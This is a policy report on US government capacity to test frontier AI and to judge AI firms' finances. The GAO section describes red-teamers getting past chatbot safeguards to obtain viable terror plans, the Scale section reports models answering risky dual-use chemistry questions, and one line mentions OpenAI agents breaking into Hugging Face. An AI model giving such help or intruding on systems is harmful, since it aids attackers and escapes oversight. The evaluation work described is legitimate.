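A week after Trump signed the executive order, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including then national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. According to Gizmodo's summary of the report, the instruction followed growing concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI would continue testing and sharing its results inside the government. Some officials thought the order gave a new group the work that CAISI was already doing.

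A detailed report on how a model broke into a network could teach others to do the same, so the center has good reason not to publish everything. But it could leave out the methods and still report whether a model passed or failed, as GAO later did with its own test.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, made a different argument for publication in a letter of 30 June. He wrote that the center's work on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models, and that open findings help other researchers build better tests. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), from his office, shows that he asked for publication only "to the extent possible" and supported a role for the NSA. The center still wasn't publishing by November.

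The effect was visible within weeks. While the export controls were in force, the center's researchers tested Anthropic's old and new safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* told customers that the researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". The public heard this from the company whose product had been tested, and the center could not publish a report that would let anyone check it, though the summary may be fair.

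### What $10 million buys

The center receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). If each employee cost $250,000, including benefits and office space, the center could afford 40 people, with nothing left for computing. That cost is a modest assumption for AI specialists, given what frontier AI companies pay. If the center spent $4 million on computing, it could afford 24 people.

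Those people would have to cover hacking, chemistry, biology and several other fields, write new tests as old ones leaked, and keep up with at least five companies. At the same assumed cost per person, Britain's roughly $80 million would pay for 320 people.

The gap between the two governments' total efforts may be smaller, because other agencies lend the center experts through the TRAINS Taskforce and the NSA pays for its own work on the classified process. But borrowed experts have other jobs, and the center still needs permanent staff who can set up a test and tell when a model scored poorly because the test was set up badly.

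The center also lost two directors in about three months. The first, Collin Burns, was a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI. The Washington Post reported that the administration asked him to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported instead that the Commerce Department chose someone else while Burns was still completing his hiring paperwork. The second, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and the center still had no permanent director in November.

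Most people who know how to test a frontier model learned to do so at a company that builds them. Excluding everyone with Burns's background would avoid some conflicts of interest, but it would leave the center with few candidates for jobs that its pay already makes hard to fill. The administration had a particular reason to be wary of Anthropic, because the two were fighting in court. Even so, it could have kept Burns out of decisions about his former employers, as ethics rules normally require, and used his knowledge in other work.

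### Closer to the White House

Around April 2026, before officials asked the center's staff to report informally to the White House, Lutnick invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, to manage the center with him. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that the three senior officials due to move to the White House would answer to Cairncross and Kratsios. A White House official said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department showed the need for the change.

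Supporters of the move reasonably argue that a test result matters only if someone with authority acts on it, and that a small laboratory office can't get a launch delayed by itself. Officials who work near the president might persuade him to press a company for more time or to use export controls. AP reported that some people also expect the move to give the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

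Critics told AP that the White House might alter or soften the center's findings to please the technology industry. An official could do this without falsifying a score, by asking for another round of tests, narrowing the question or withholding the report. Trump promised on 29 September that he would "never stifle the growth" of AI, so a tester who reports to his staff knows that an alarming result could be unwelcome.

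So far the public evidence supports the critics more than the supporters. In November the center's budget was still $10 million, and Cairncross, one of the two officials invited to help run it, had been among those who stopped its reports. He had left his post by late November, and a temporary replacement now fills his place in the new chain of command. The closer connection may have brought influence in private, but outsiders cannot confirm this while the results and the framework remain secret.

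### What GAO learned without permission

GAO showed in 2026 that government staff can also test a model without the company's help. That spring its staff covertly tested the commercial versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini to see whether they would help plan a terrorist attack. GAO published the results on 18 November. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) describes four tests, one for each model. Two were about an attack with explosives and two about an attack meant to cause economic damage.

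GAO's testers got information that could be used in an attack from each of the four models in less than 12 hours. Experts who reviewed the answers for GAO judged that the methods would work. At some point, every model refused to give information or removed it, or its provider suspended the account, but the testers got around these safeguards each time.

One company told GAO that its model had given harmless answers to a third of more than 300 prompts, refused another third and steered the rest toward something safer. Kevin Walsh of GAO replied that the testers had still obtained what they wanted. His point matters more for this kind of risk, because a safeguard that blocks most attempts doesn't help much if an attacker can keep trying until one succeeds.

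GAO's method was too limited to rank the four models, because it tested each one only once and used two different scenarios. Anthropic disputed the comparison. GAO responsibly withheld the prompts and which model received which scenario, but this means other researchers can't repeat the work. The results also don't show how much the chatbots added to what a determined person could have found with a search engine. All four companies said their products had improved since the spring.

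Unlike the Commerce Department's center, GAO answers to Congress and didn't need the companies' goodwill, so it could publish a conclusion that embarrassed all four. But GAO could test only what the companies had already released, with the safeguards switched on. Although it found a way past the safeguards, it couldn't measure everything the models could do without them.

### Letting a company build the test

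An agency that lacks specialists can also have a company build its tests. In October 2026 Scale AI, which builds tests and sells evaluation services to governments and businesses, published DualChem, a chemistry benchmark developed with the center. The two have worked together since February 2025 under a cooperative research agreement. A federal laboratory can contribute staff and equipment under such an agreement but, unlike in an ordinary contract, doesn't pay its partner, which suits a center with little money.

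The government chose the subject, and experts compiled 600 questions whose answers could help either a legitimate chemist or someone trying to cause harm. Evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed the questions. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on them. The models generally answered about half correctly, and the best reached roughly 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

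Scale expected models to answer questions with high benefit and low risk, and to refuse those with low benefit and high risk. It found no such pattern. Models usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use for the question.

Scale kept the questions private so that developers could not train on them, which addresses the problem the center found with DeepSeek's scores. The benchmark is only indirect evidence of what Scale calls "uplift", the extra help a model gives a novice, because a model might answer exam questions correctly and still be a poor guide for someone with no training. To measure uplift directly, researchers would have to compare novices who use a model with novices who don't.

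Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said the company could build similar tests "over and over again" in any field the government cared about, while officials analyzed the results and made the decisions. This would let a small staff cover more subjects, but it would also create the principal-agent problem that agencies have with security contractors, because officials would need their own chemist to tell whether the questions measured the right thing. Scale may also have a conflict of interest, because Meta, which develops its own AI models, bought 49% of the company in 2025.

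### What the September accord leaves to the companies

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed a voluntary safety accord with the leaders of the largest American AI companies. The signers included Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Elon Musk for xAI. Jensen Huang also signed for Nvidia, which makes most of the chips these companies use.

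The companies agreed to set up "robust internal controls" and hire an "independent external auditor" to assess whether those controls work, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). A committee of each company's board would then consider the auditors' reports. The accord also covers protections against unintended access to systems, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). This was a pressing concern after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July.

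Trump called the accord "morally binding". Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that he also said the companies would be "policing each other". But the steps that Rugaber and colleagues describe give no company a way to inspect another. Each company designs its own controls and chooses its own auditor, and its own directors decide whether the auditor's findings require action. None of the steps requires a company to give its model to a government tester.

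FedRAMP's troubled review of Microsoft's software gives some reason for caution about auditors paid by the company they audit, though such auditors can still do honest work. That review also relied on assessors whom Microsoft had paid, but FedRAMP could at least threaten to withhold approval. The accord gives no government office that role, although Trump said he would appoint about ten people to watch over the enterprise.

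The case for leaving much of this work to the companies is that they know their models best, can test them continuously during development, and can stop a release without waiting for a government decision. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the signing. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told AP that the accord aimed to balance room for innovation with regulation, and that innovation includes making models safer.

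Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the risks. He pointed out that the public suffers the harm from unsafe decisions. OpenAI's halt doesn't disprove his argument, because a company can be careful one month and hurry the next because a competitor is ahead, and the accord gives the government no way to object. The accord does say that it "may make sense to codify these steps" later.

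Several companies made similar promises in 2023, when they gave the Biden White House eight voluntary commitments on AI safety. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, later scored how well the companies had kept them, using only what each had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and scores varied widely. The method can't distinguish a company that broke a promise from one that kept it without disclosing that it had. Researchers would have the same difficulty with the 2026 accord unless the companies publish their auditors' reports. By November, the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

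## Can government staff judge the prices and finances of AI companies?

Government staff can judge an AI company's prices and finances only in part, because the most useful figures are often missing or private. A contracting officer often has to decide whether a price is fair without knowing what the product costs the company to supply. Anthropic published its accounts before selling shares to the public in November 2026, but OpenAI has not yet published its own. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has started to measure what the AI industry owes, but the financing is so complex that it is hard to tell who would lose money if a large AI company failed.

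### When a seller has to reveal its costs

The Truthful Cost or Pricing Data Act lets the government see a seller's costs before agreeing to a price. For a large contract awarded without competition, the seller hands over facts such as wages, suppliers' quotes and overheads, and certifies that they are accurate, complete and current. If a wrong figure raised the price, the government can recover the difference. From October 2025 the rule covered contracts worth more than $2.5 million. Congress then raised the threshold to $10 million for Pentagon contracts signed after June 2026.

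A contracting officer may not demand certified data when companies compete on price, when a law or regulation sets the price, or when the product is commercial. A product generally counts as commercial if private customers use that type of product and the company has sold it or offered it to the public. The reasoning is that companies will keep prices down to avoid losing customers. This works for laptops but less well for military software, which may have few private buyers. Palantir's 2016 court victory pushed agencies toward commercial products, whose costs they can't demand to see.

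Cost data would be less useful for judging the price of software than the price of a truck, because an extra copy of a program costs almost nothing to make. In 2024 Palantir kept about 80 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying the direct costs of providing its products. An officer can see from this that Palantir charges far more than it spends on running the software, but not how much of the past development cost each customer should pay.

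The officer can instead compare the offer with:

- the price the government paid for the same product before
- the prices private customers pay, if the company will supply invoices
- the company's published price list
- rivals' prices for something similar
- the agency's own estimate of what the work should cost

All of these comparisons can mislead. Large private customers negotiate discounts and keep them secret. An agency can't estimate the cost of an AI project without someone who knows how much computing it needs. Earlier prices may also have been too high. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general examined 47 spare parts from TransDigm, an aircraft-parts company, and found $16.1 million in excess profit on 46 of them. Contracting officers had compared the prices with earlier ones, which were inflated too.

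### One Palantir order, line by line

HigherGov (2026), a private site that repackages federal contract records, lists an order that the Army gave Palantir in March 2026:

| Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|
| W519TC25D0039-W56KGY26F0031 | The second half identifies the order. The first half identifies the 2025 contract behind it, probably the Army's enterprise agreement |
| "Capability drop 2" licenses and field service representatives | Software for the Army's intelligence system, and Palantir staff to support it |
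| Fixed price | The Army pays the agreed amount, whatever Palantir spends |
| Not competed, only one source | The Army decided that only Palantir could supply this |
| Commercial item | Palantir did not have to certify its costs |
| Up to $38.7 million, with $16.5 million obligated | The Army had committed 43% of the maximum |
| 16 March 2026 to 15 March 2027 | The order lasts one year |

The listing doesn't give the number of licenses, users or support staff, so an outsider can't work out what the Army paid for each. Suppose $8.7 million went to support staff and $30 million to licenses. A license would cost $3,000 a year with 10,000 users, but $15,000 with 2,000 users. The contracting officer should have the real numbers, and may also have a good benchmark, because Palantir and BAE Systems earlier competed for work on the same intelligence system at fixed prices.

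The "only one source" entry is weaker evidence than it looks. When an agency has a contract with a single company, it doesn't hold a new competition for each order under it, so the entry may just repeat the reason for the original contract.

HigherGov (2026) also lists a January order for the Maven Smart System, worth up to $3.2 million, under the same parent contract. It was again a fixed-price order, placed without competition and as a commercial item. Both orders were above the $2.5 million limit then in force, so the commercial exemption mattered. An order of the Maven order's size would now fall below the Pentagon's $10 million limit and would not need the exemption.

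These amounts come from HigherGov alone, and parts of its listings are out of date. Both still list Dianne Feinstein, who died in 2023, as a senator for California. The March record was last changed three days before the order began, so it would not include any later spending. Anyone relying on it can check the order number on USAspending, the government's official spending site. A match would rule out a copying error by HigherGov, but not a mistake by the Army office that entered the data. USAspending doesn't normally show the price of each license either.

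The same gap would matter more in larger deals. Feinberg's "Funding Palantir" memo allowed for spending about six times as much as the March order, but it didn't name a product whose price anyone could compare.

### The one-dollar deals

In August 2025, GSA announced that OpenAI would provide ChatGPT Enterprise to federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year. Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of government for $1 a few days later. Google then charged 47 cents per agency for Gemini through 2026, and xAI charged 42 cents for Grok until March 2027.

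Companies often charge very little at first to win customers who will pay more later. A low initial price can also help an agency find out whether staff use a tool before spending much on it. But the agency should compare prices over the whole time it expects to use the product. In a hypothetical case, an agency with 5,000 staff could pay one company $200 per person each year, or $3 million over three years. A rival offers the first year for $1 and then charges $350 per person each year, which comes to $3.5 million over the same period.

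A $1 deal also makes it harder for a contracting officer to judge the renewal price, because the easiest comparison, last year's price, is no guide to what is fair. By the time the deal ends, staff may have built their work around the tool, which makes it harder to switch. An agency can protect itself by negotiating a maximum renewal price at the start, while several companies are still competing for its business.

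Anthropic's deal never reached a normal renewal, because President Trump banned its technology about halfway through the first year. He wrote that the government "will not do business with them again", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. OpenAI's introductory year ended in August 2026, and it is unclear what agencies paid afterwards. Its half-price offer on cyber models through 2028 suggests that it still uses discounts to attract government customers, but those models are a different product. Google's offer runs out at the end of December, so its renewal prices will be an early test of how well agencies negotiate.

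### Will the supplier last?

Before awarding a contract, a contracting officer has to check that the company has enough money to do the work or can get it. The Pentagon has contract auditors and financial specialists who can help. But the check covers the company that signs the contract. In the benefits example, that would be the contractor that built the claims agent, not the frontier AI company whose model the agent needs.

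Private companies don't have to publish their accounts. The writer Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 public, and the Financial Times verified his reporting, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, so it spent about $2.60 for every dollar it earned. Nearly half of that spending went to Microsoft, so OpenAI's survival depends partly on the terms it gets from one supplier.

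OpenAI's net loss was $60.4 billion, but its operating loss, which leaves out items such as changes in the value of financial contracts, was $20.92 billion. The operating loss is a better measure of how much the business itself was losing.

The same distinction matters even more for Anthropic. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that the company's $80 billion paper loss came from notes that convert into shares. As Anthropic became more valuable, it recorded the notes as a larger debt. The company still took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026, and it had $131 billion on hand.

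Anthropic's revenue in those six months was $16.28 billion, up 1,300% from a year earlier, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). The company spent $2.4 billion serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for developing future models.

Anthropic's long-term finances are riskier. It has promised to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing, and must pay much of that even if customers barely use its models. Including chip leases, Kahn puts the total at up to $750 billion and Mowshowitz puts it at roughly $800 billion. In June, customers were contracted to buy only about $10.8 billion more from Anthropic, or roughly $1 for every $44 of its cloud commitments. Many customers can cut their use or leave at short notice.

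If its quarterly revenue stayed at the third-quarter level of $16.8 billion, Anthropic would need all of its revenue for about seven years to cover its $475 billion in commitments. The money isn't all due at once, and revenue may keep growing quickly. But the company told investors that it must expand revenue "rapidly" to meet these commitments, and that it expects growth to slow.

Under financial pressure, a company with this much cash is more likely to raise prices, limit use or retire an older model that an agency has already tested than to collapse suddenly. If competition pushes prices down instead, agencies save money but their suppliers become financially weaker.

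Anthropic has been offering business customers lower prices if they sign multi-year deals that commit them to a minimum amount of spending and can't be canceled. An agency would find that hard to accept, since it normally can't promise money that Congress has not yet provided. It would also lose some of its freedom to switch to another supplier.

### What going public reveals

OpenAI and Anthropic both began the process of selling shares to the public in June 2026, but only Anthropic has finished:

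| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Submitted a confidential draft to the SEC on 1 June | Had filed confidential paperwork by 8 June |
| August | | Finance chief told staff the company would list in 2027, or sooner |
| October | Published its prospectus on 26 October | |
| November | Priced its shares on 18 November, with trading due to start the next day | |
| Early December | Publicly traded | Still raising private money; listing expected in the first half of 2027 |

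The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates share sales. Its staff read a company's draft prospectus in private and ask for changes. Anthropic (2026) began this stage on 1 June, and OpenAI had also reached it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). The company then has to publish the drafts and final version at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Outsiders had 23 days to read Anthropic's prospectus before the company set a price, while SEC staff had held a draft for almost five months.

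The SEC's review checks whether the company has disclosed what investors need to know, but does not judge the business itself. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". Executives can still face lawsuits or prosecution if they mislead investors. The SEC waits at least 20 business days before publishing its staff's questions, so outsiders cannot judge how rigorously the staff questioned Anthropic until mid-December at the earliest.

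Anthropic sold about 956 million new shares at $83 each, raising roughly $79 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). Existing shareholders sold the rest of the offering, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). With the cash it already had, Anthropic could cover a little under half of its $475 billion in cloud commitments.

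The prospectus also helps buyers by explaining who controls the company. The seven founders share control of 50.1% of the votes on most matters, while a separate trust can choose a majority of the directors. Anthropic will now have to publish results every quarter and report major events promptly, so an agency can see trouble developing. But a contracting officer can't use these reports to check whether the agency is paying more than other customers.

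Agencies that depend on OpenAI will have to wait for the same information. In August, its finance chief left open a listing in 2026, according to *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026), but that now looks very unlikely. *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI has cut the amount it hopes to raise privately from $30 billion to no more than $20 billion, and lowered its target valuation from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. Investors doubted the valuation, according to Financial Times reporting relayed in *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* (Kitson, 2026). Investors who think a price is too high don't necessarily expect the company to fail, but officials who rely on ChatGPT have little other information to judge it by.

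### Would a failure spread?

If a frontier AI company failed, companies that relied on its promised payments could lose money too. Suppose an AI company agrees to rent computing power from a cloud company for ten years. Relying on that agreement, the cloud company leases a new data center, and the builder borrows from insurers and investment funds to construct it. If the AI company stops paying, the cloud company still owes rent on the data center. If the cloud company can't find another tenant or walks away from the lease, the builder may default on its loans and the lenders may lose money. A chipmaker that had invested in the AI company and then sold it chips would lose its investment and a customer.

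The Federal Reserve has done the most visible work on this risk. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that seven companies have about $3 trillion in leases, contracts and guarantees that they don't record as debt. On 10 November Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, warned that disappointing returns from AI could make share prices fall sharply. *Fed's Bowman Warns Disappointing AI Returns Could Trigger Equity Correction* (EconoTimes, 2026) also put AI-linked borrowing for 2026 at more than $800 billion.

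Three months earlier, Gomes (2026) criticized the central bank in *The Fed doesn't know who's financing the $3 trillion AI boom* for not knowing where the money came from. The Fed has since made more progress in finding out how much companies owe than whom they owe it to. Fed governor Michael Barr said on 16 November that complex financing could make it harder for investors to identify who bears the losses, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026).

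*US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent dismissed the idea of "systemic" risk from the AI boom in October. There is a reasonable case for his view. When technology shares crashed in 2000, shareholders lost trillions of dollars but the banking system held up. The 2008 crisis did far more damage because banks had borrowed heavily and owned bad loans. The AI boom at first looked more like 2000, but it becomes more like 2008 as companies borrow more.

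Treasury's best-documented work on AI concerns hacking, and an official who knows how to protect a payment system doesn't necessarily know whether OpenAI can pay its cloud bill. *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reports that Bessent became involved partly because of warnings that advanced models could help attackers disrupt the systems banks use to send money. *Amid protesters and a midterm, AI dominates Bessent hearing* (Williams, 2026) describes how members of both parties pressed him about AI at a House hearing in September.

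Bessent also chairs the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which brings together the heads of the main financial regulators. The council set up a working group in December 2025 to study how AI could strengthen the financial system and what risks it creates, and discussed AI's financial impact in July 2026. At its September meeting, members heard about "financial and technological innovation" and concluded that the financial system remained resilient. The official summary, reposted as *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), does not mention AI companies.

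The council approved a budget of $9.3 million for fiscal 2027 to run its office and its insurance expert's office. At $250,000 per employee, that would pay for about 37 people to watch the whole financial system, though they can draw on the much larger staffs of the Fed and other members. The council's strongest power is to place a large non-bank company under the Fed's supervision. But the law limits this power to companies that mainly do financial business, so the council could probably use it on a fund that lends to data centers but not on Anthropic or OpenAI.

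The SEC has more staff, but they have many other companies to review. It had about 4,200 employees in May 2025, down from 5,000 a few months earlier. In February 2025 it created a unit of about 30 specialists to pursue cyber-related fraud and fraud involving new technologies, including AI. That April the SEC accused the founder of Nate, a shopping app, of raising money by claiming that AI completed purchases when workers did most of them by hand. This kind of case punishes false claims after investors have lost money and doesn't require staff to judge whether an honest AI company has promised to buy too much computing.

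There is no clear public evidence that Treasury, the council or the SEC has a permanent team that analyzes frontier AI companies' finances. SEC reviewers had to read Anthropic's accounts, so some staff do part of this work, and regulators may do more in private. But an agency that wanted to know whether its model supplier would still be in business in five years would not know which of these offices to ask.

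### Could the government end up as an owner?

In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might guarantee some of the industry's borrowing for chips. She soon withdrew the remark, and David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said there would be no federal bailout for AI. A guarantee would make borrowing cheaper, but taxpayers would have to pay if the companies defaulted.

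The government could also buy shares. The best-known recent case is Intel, which makes chips rather than frontier models. In August 2025 the Commerce Department agreed to take a stake of about 10% in the company in return for $8.9 billion, most of which the government had already promised Intel as grants. Unlike a grant, the stake gives taxpayers a gain if the shares rise.

A similar stake in a frontier AI company would create a conflict between owning the company and overseeing it. The Commerce Department also houses the center that tests frontier models. If the center's staff found a dangerous flaw in a model, publishing the result or delaying the launch could reduce the value of the department's shares. Contracting officers might also feel pressure to buy from that company instead of its rivals. Giving the shares to a separate office with no say over testing or buying would reduce the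 conflict, but a president who wanted the investment to succeed could still influence that office, the testing and the buying.

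## What would give the government more capacity of its own?

Owning a stake in an AI company would not give the government people who can test a model or question an invoice. Proposals for adding such people, or making better use of those it has, vary widely in cost and supporting evidence. Better contract terms are the cheapest and could start with the next purchase. Hiring takes longer, and most new institutions would need an act of Congress. Agencies also need a few skilled employees before most of the other remedies can work, because a right to test a supplier's model is of little use without staff who can do the testing.

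### Technologists on two-year terms

OPM launched the US Tech Force in December 2025 to bring technologists, most of them early in their careers, into agencies for up to two years. OPM wanted 1,000 people in the first group. By mid-November 2026 about 500 had started work, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). Scott Kupor, OPM's director, said the program was "going really well".

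Most of the 500 arrived recently. Agencies had hired roughly 200 people by late May, according to FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program* (2026). But only 10 had started when Kupor blamed the government's "heavyweight process" in Nextgov's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026). The Energy Department's chief information officer said in June that onboarding new hires took too long. FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, was temporarily put on leave for an August post saying that the preference for veterans had made hiring difficult.

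Even at half its target, the program is larger than earlier ones. The Biden administration's AI hiring drive brought in about 250 people in a year, and its US Digital Corps had 70 in its 2024 class, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*. But thousands of technologists have left the government, and a recent graduate can't immediately replace an engineer who spent ten years learning how an agency's payment system works.

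OPM finds and assesses the applicants, while agencies hire them, pay them and choose their projects. Kupor presented this direct hiring as a break with earlier programs, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025). Direct hiring puts engineers under the officials whose systems they are fixing, but an agency with no spare money may get no engineers. The Presidential Management Fellows program also left the final choice to agencies, and about half of its finalists never got a federal job. The Institute recommends that Congress fund the new program directly and that agencies use interim security clearances, which let people start before the full investigation ends.

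OPM is nevertheless expanding this kind of recruiting. The Pentagon started its own branch, "War Force", in June (Graham 2026, *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent*). In August, OPM set a government-wide goal that early-career workers make up at least a third of outside hires (Newhouse 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*).

About 30 companies support the Tech Force, including Palantir, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI. They can train members, nominate employees and promise to consider former members for jobs. OPM appears to expect most of the program's experienced managers to come from these companies. Managers must resign or take unpaid leave, but the program expects they will be able to keep shares their employers have promised them, subject to a review of each case.

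These ties limit what the managers can do. A Palantir engineer might be the best person in an agency to judge Palantir's renewal price, but the criminal conflict-of-interest law would normally bar an engineer with Palantir shares and a job waiting there from taking part in that decision. The agency could ask the engineer to work on another supplier's system instead, but the engineer might then learn a competitor's secrets.

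Because of the two-year limit, agencies will also lose people soon after they become useful. The Institute suggests letting former members apply for permanent posts without competing against the public, as Peace Corps volunteers can. If OPM reached its target of 1,000 recruits a year and all of them stayed for two years, the program would have 2,000 members at a time, or about 3% of the cyber and technology workforce that GAO counted in 2024. Its published projects mostly involve modernizing old systems, so the program would probably help the benefits agency more than the center that tests frontier models.

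### How Britain hired its testers

The British AI Security Institute shows that a government can recruit people who understand frontier models. It started in 2023 and by 2025 had more than 100 technical staff, including researchers who had worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It advertised salaries of up to £145,000 (less than $200,000), close to the cap on ordinary federal pay in the United States.

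Pay therefore can't be the whole explanation. The institute used a technical allowance to pay specialists more than other civil servants, gave them plenty of computing power and had strong support from the prime minister's office at the start. An American center could copy all of this, but it would face stiffer competition for staff because AI companies in San Francisco generally pay more than those in London. The recent removal of a director who had worked at Anthropic may also put off other candidates from industry.

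Testers from AI companies may also go easy on a company they hope to rejoin. Longer terms would help, as would a rule against testing their last employer's systems. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has long hired program managers for terms of three to five years, which is enough time to see a project through.

### Putting the testing center into law

The Commerce Department's testing center exists only because successive administrations have chosen to keep it. The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would write the center into law. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill on 18 June 2026 with three Republican co-sponsors and one Democratic one, and the House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 a week later. The bill appears to have gone no further, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January.

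The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would make the center harder to abolish but would add little to its powers. Testing would stay voluntary, and the director would have no authority to regulate. The bill would bar governments from using what a company shares with the center to regulate the related activity. This would encourage companies to cooperate, but if a test on an unreleased model revealed a serious danger, officials could find it harder to act on the result.

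The director could publish evaluations, but would need a company's consent to publish information from it. Nothing in the text would protect a director who published against the White House's wishes, so it might not have prevented the June order to stop publishing. The committee also added tasks for the center, including working on standards for AI agents and tracking how far AI can do AI research by itself.

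The bill would authorize $20 million a year, double the center's current budget. Obernolte called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The center could pay up to 15 experts as much as the vice president's official salary, a little under $300,000. That would roughly match the base pay of experienced engineers at frontier AI companies, but not the shares they also receive. Obernolte proposed lifting the limit of 15 experts, but withdrew that proposal too.

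Under the assumptions by which the center's current budget pays for 24 people, $20 million would pay for 48 and $100 million for 240. Even after authorizing the money, Congress has to provide it in a separate spending bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still working from a draft of the Commerce Department's bill on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year.

A broader draft from Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would give the center $100 million a year for three years, FedScoop reported. The draft would also override many state AI laws, and civil society and labor groups immediately opposed it, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Supporters of a bigger center might have to accept weaker state regulation to get it.

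### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The government could also rely on outside testers if it changed who hires them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit AI auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each company. Auditors would then have less reason to please the companies they audit, because a company could not choose its auditor or drop one after a harsh report.

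The best evidence for this idea comes from an experiment on factory pollution audits that began in the Indian state of Gujarat in 2009. Plants there normally chose and paid their own auditors. For some plants, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had others recheck some of their measurements. Those auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

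The researchers changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show how much random assignment achieved by itself. Rechecking would also be harder with AI. A second inspector can measure the same chimney, but two competent testers can get different scores from one model by giving it different tools. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. The group's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people.

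The opt-in fee is the clearinghouse's main weakness. If one of the roughly five frontier companies left, the clearinghouse could lose a fifth of the money, and the company most worried about its results would have the strongest reason to leave. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that a nonprofit could run the fund instead, but voluntary payments would create the same problem.

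In a separate proposal, the Federation of American Scientists recommends using federally funded research centers, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to check the NSA's classified assessments. These centers already have cleared staff and secure buildings, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. However, the government funds them, so they might hesitate to tell an agency that pays them that its test is wrong. MITRE's contract for the flaw catalog nearly lapsed, which showed how suddenly that funding can stop.

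A clearinghouse could start with the audits companies have already promised. The White House's AI task force has met with the companies that signed September's accord and set a deadline for an external auditor, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Companies that pick their own auditors now may be reluctant to give up that choice later.

### What other regulators' experience suggests

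Federal examiners work with the largest American banks all year and can see their internal records. A similar team at a frontier AI company could examine models that only employees use. Testing before public release may come too late to catch problems with these models. Examiners would also learn how the company makes decisions, which benchmarks can't measure.

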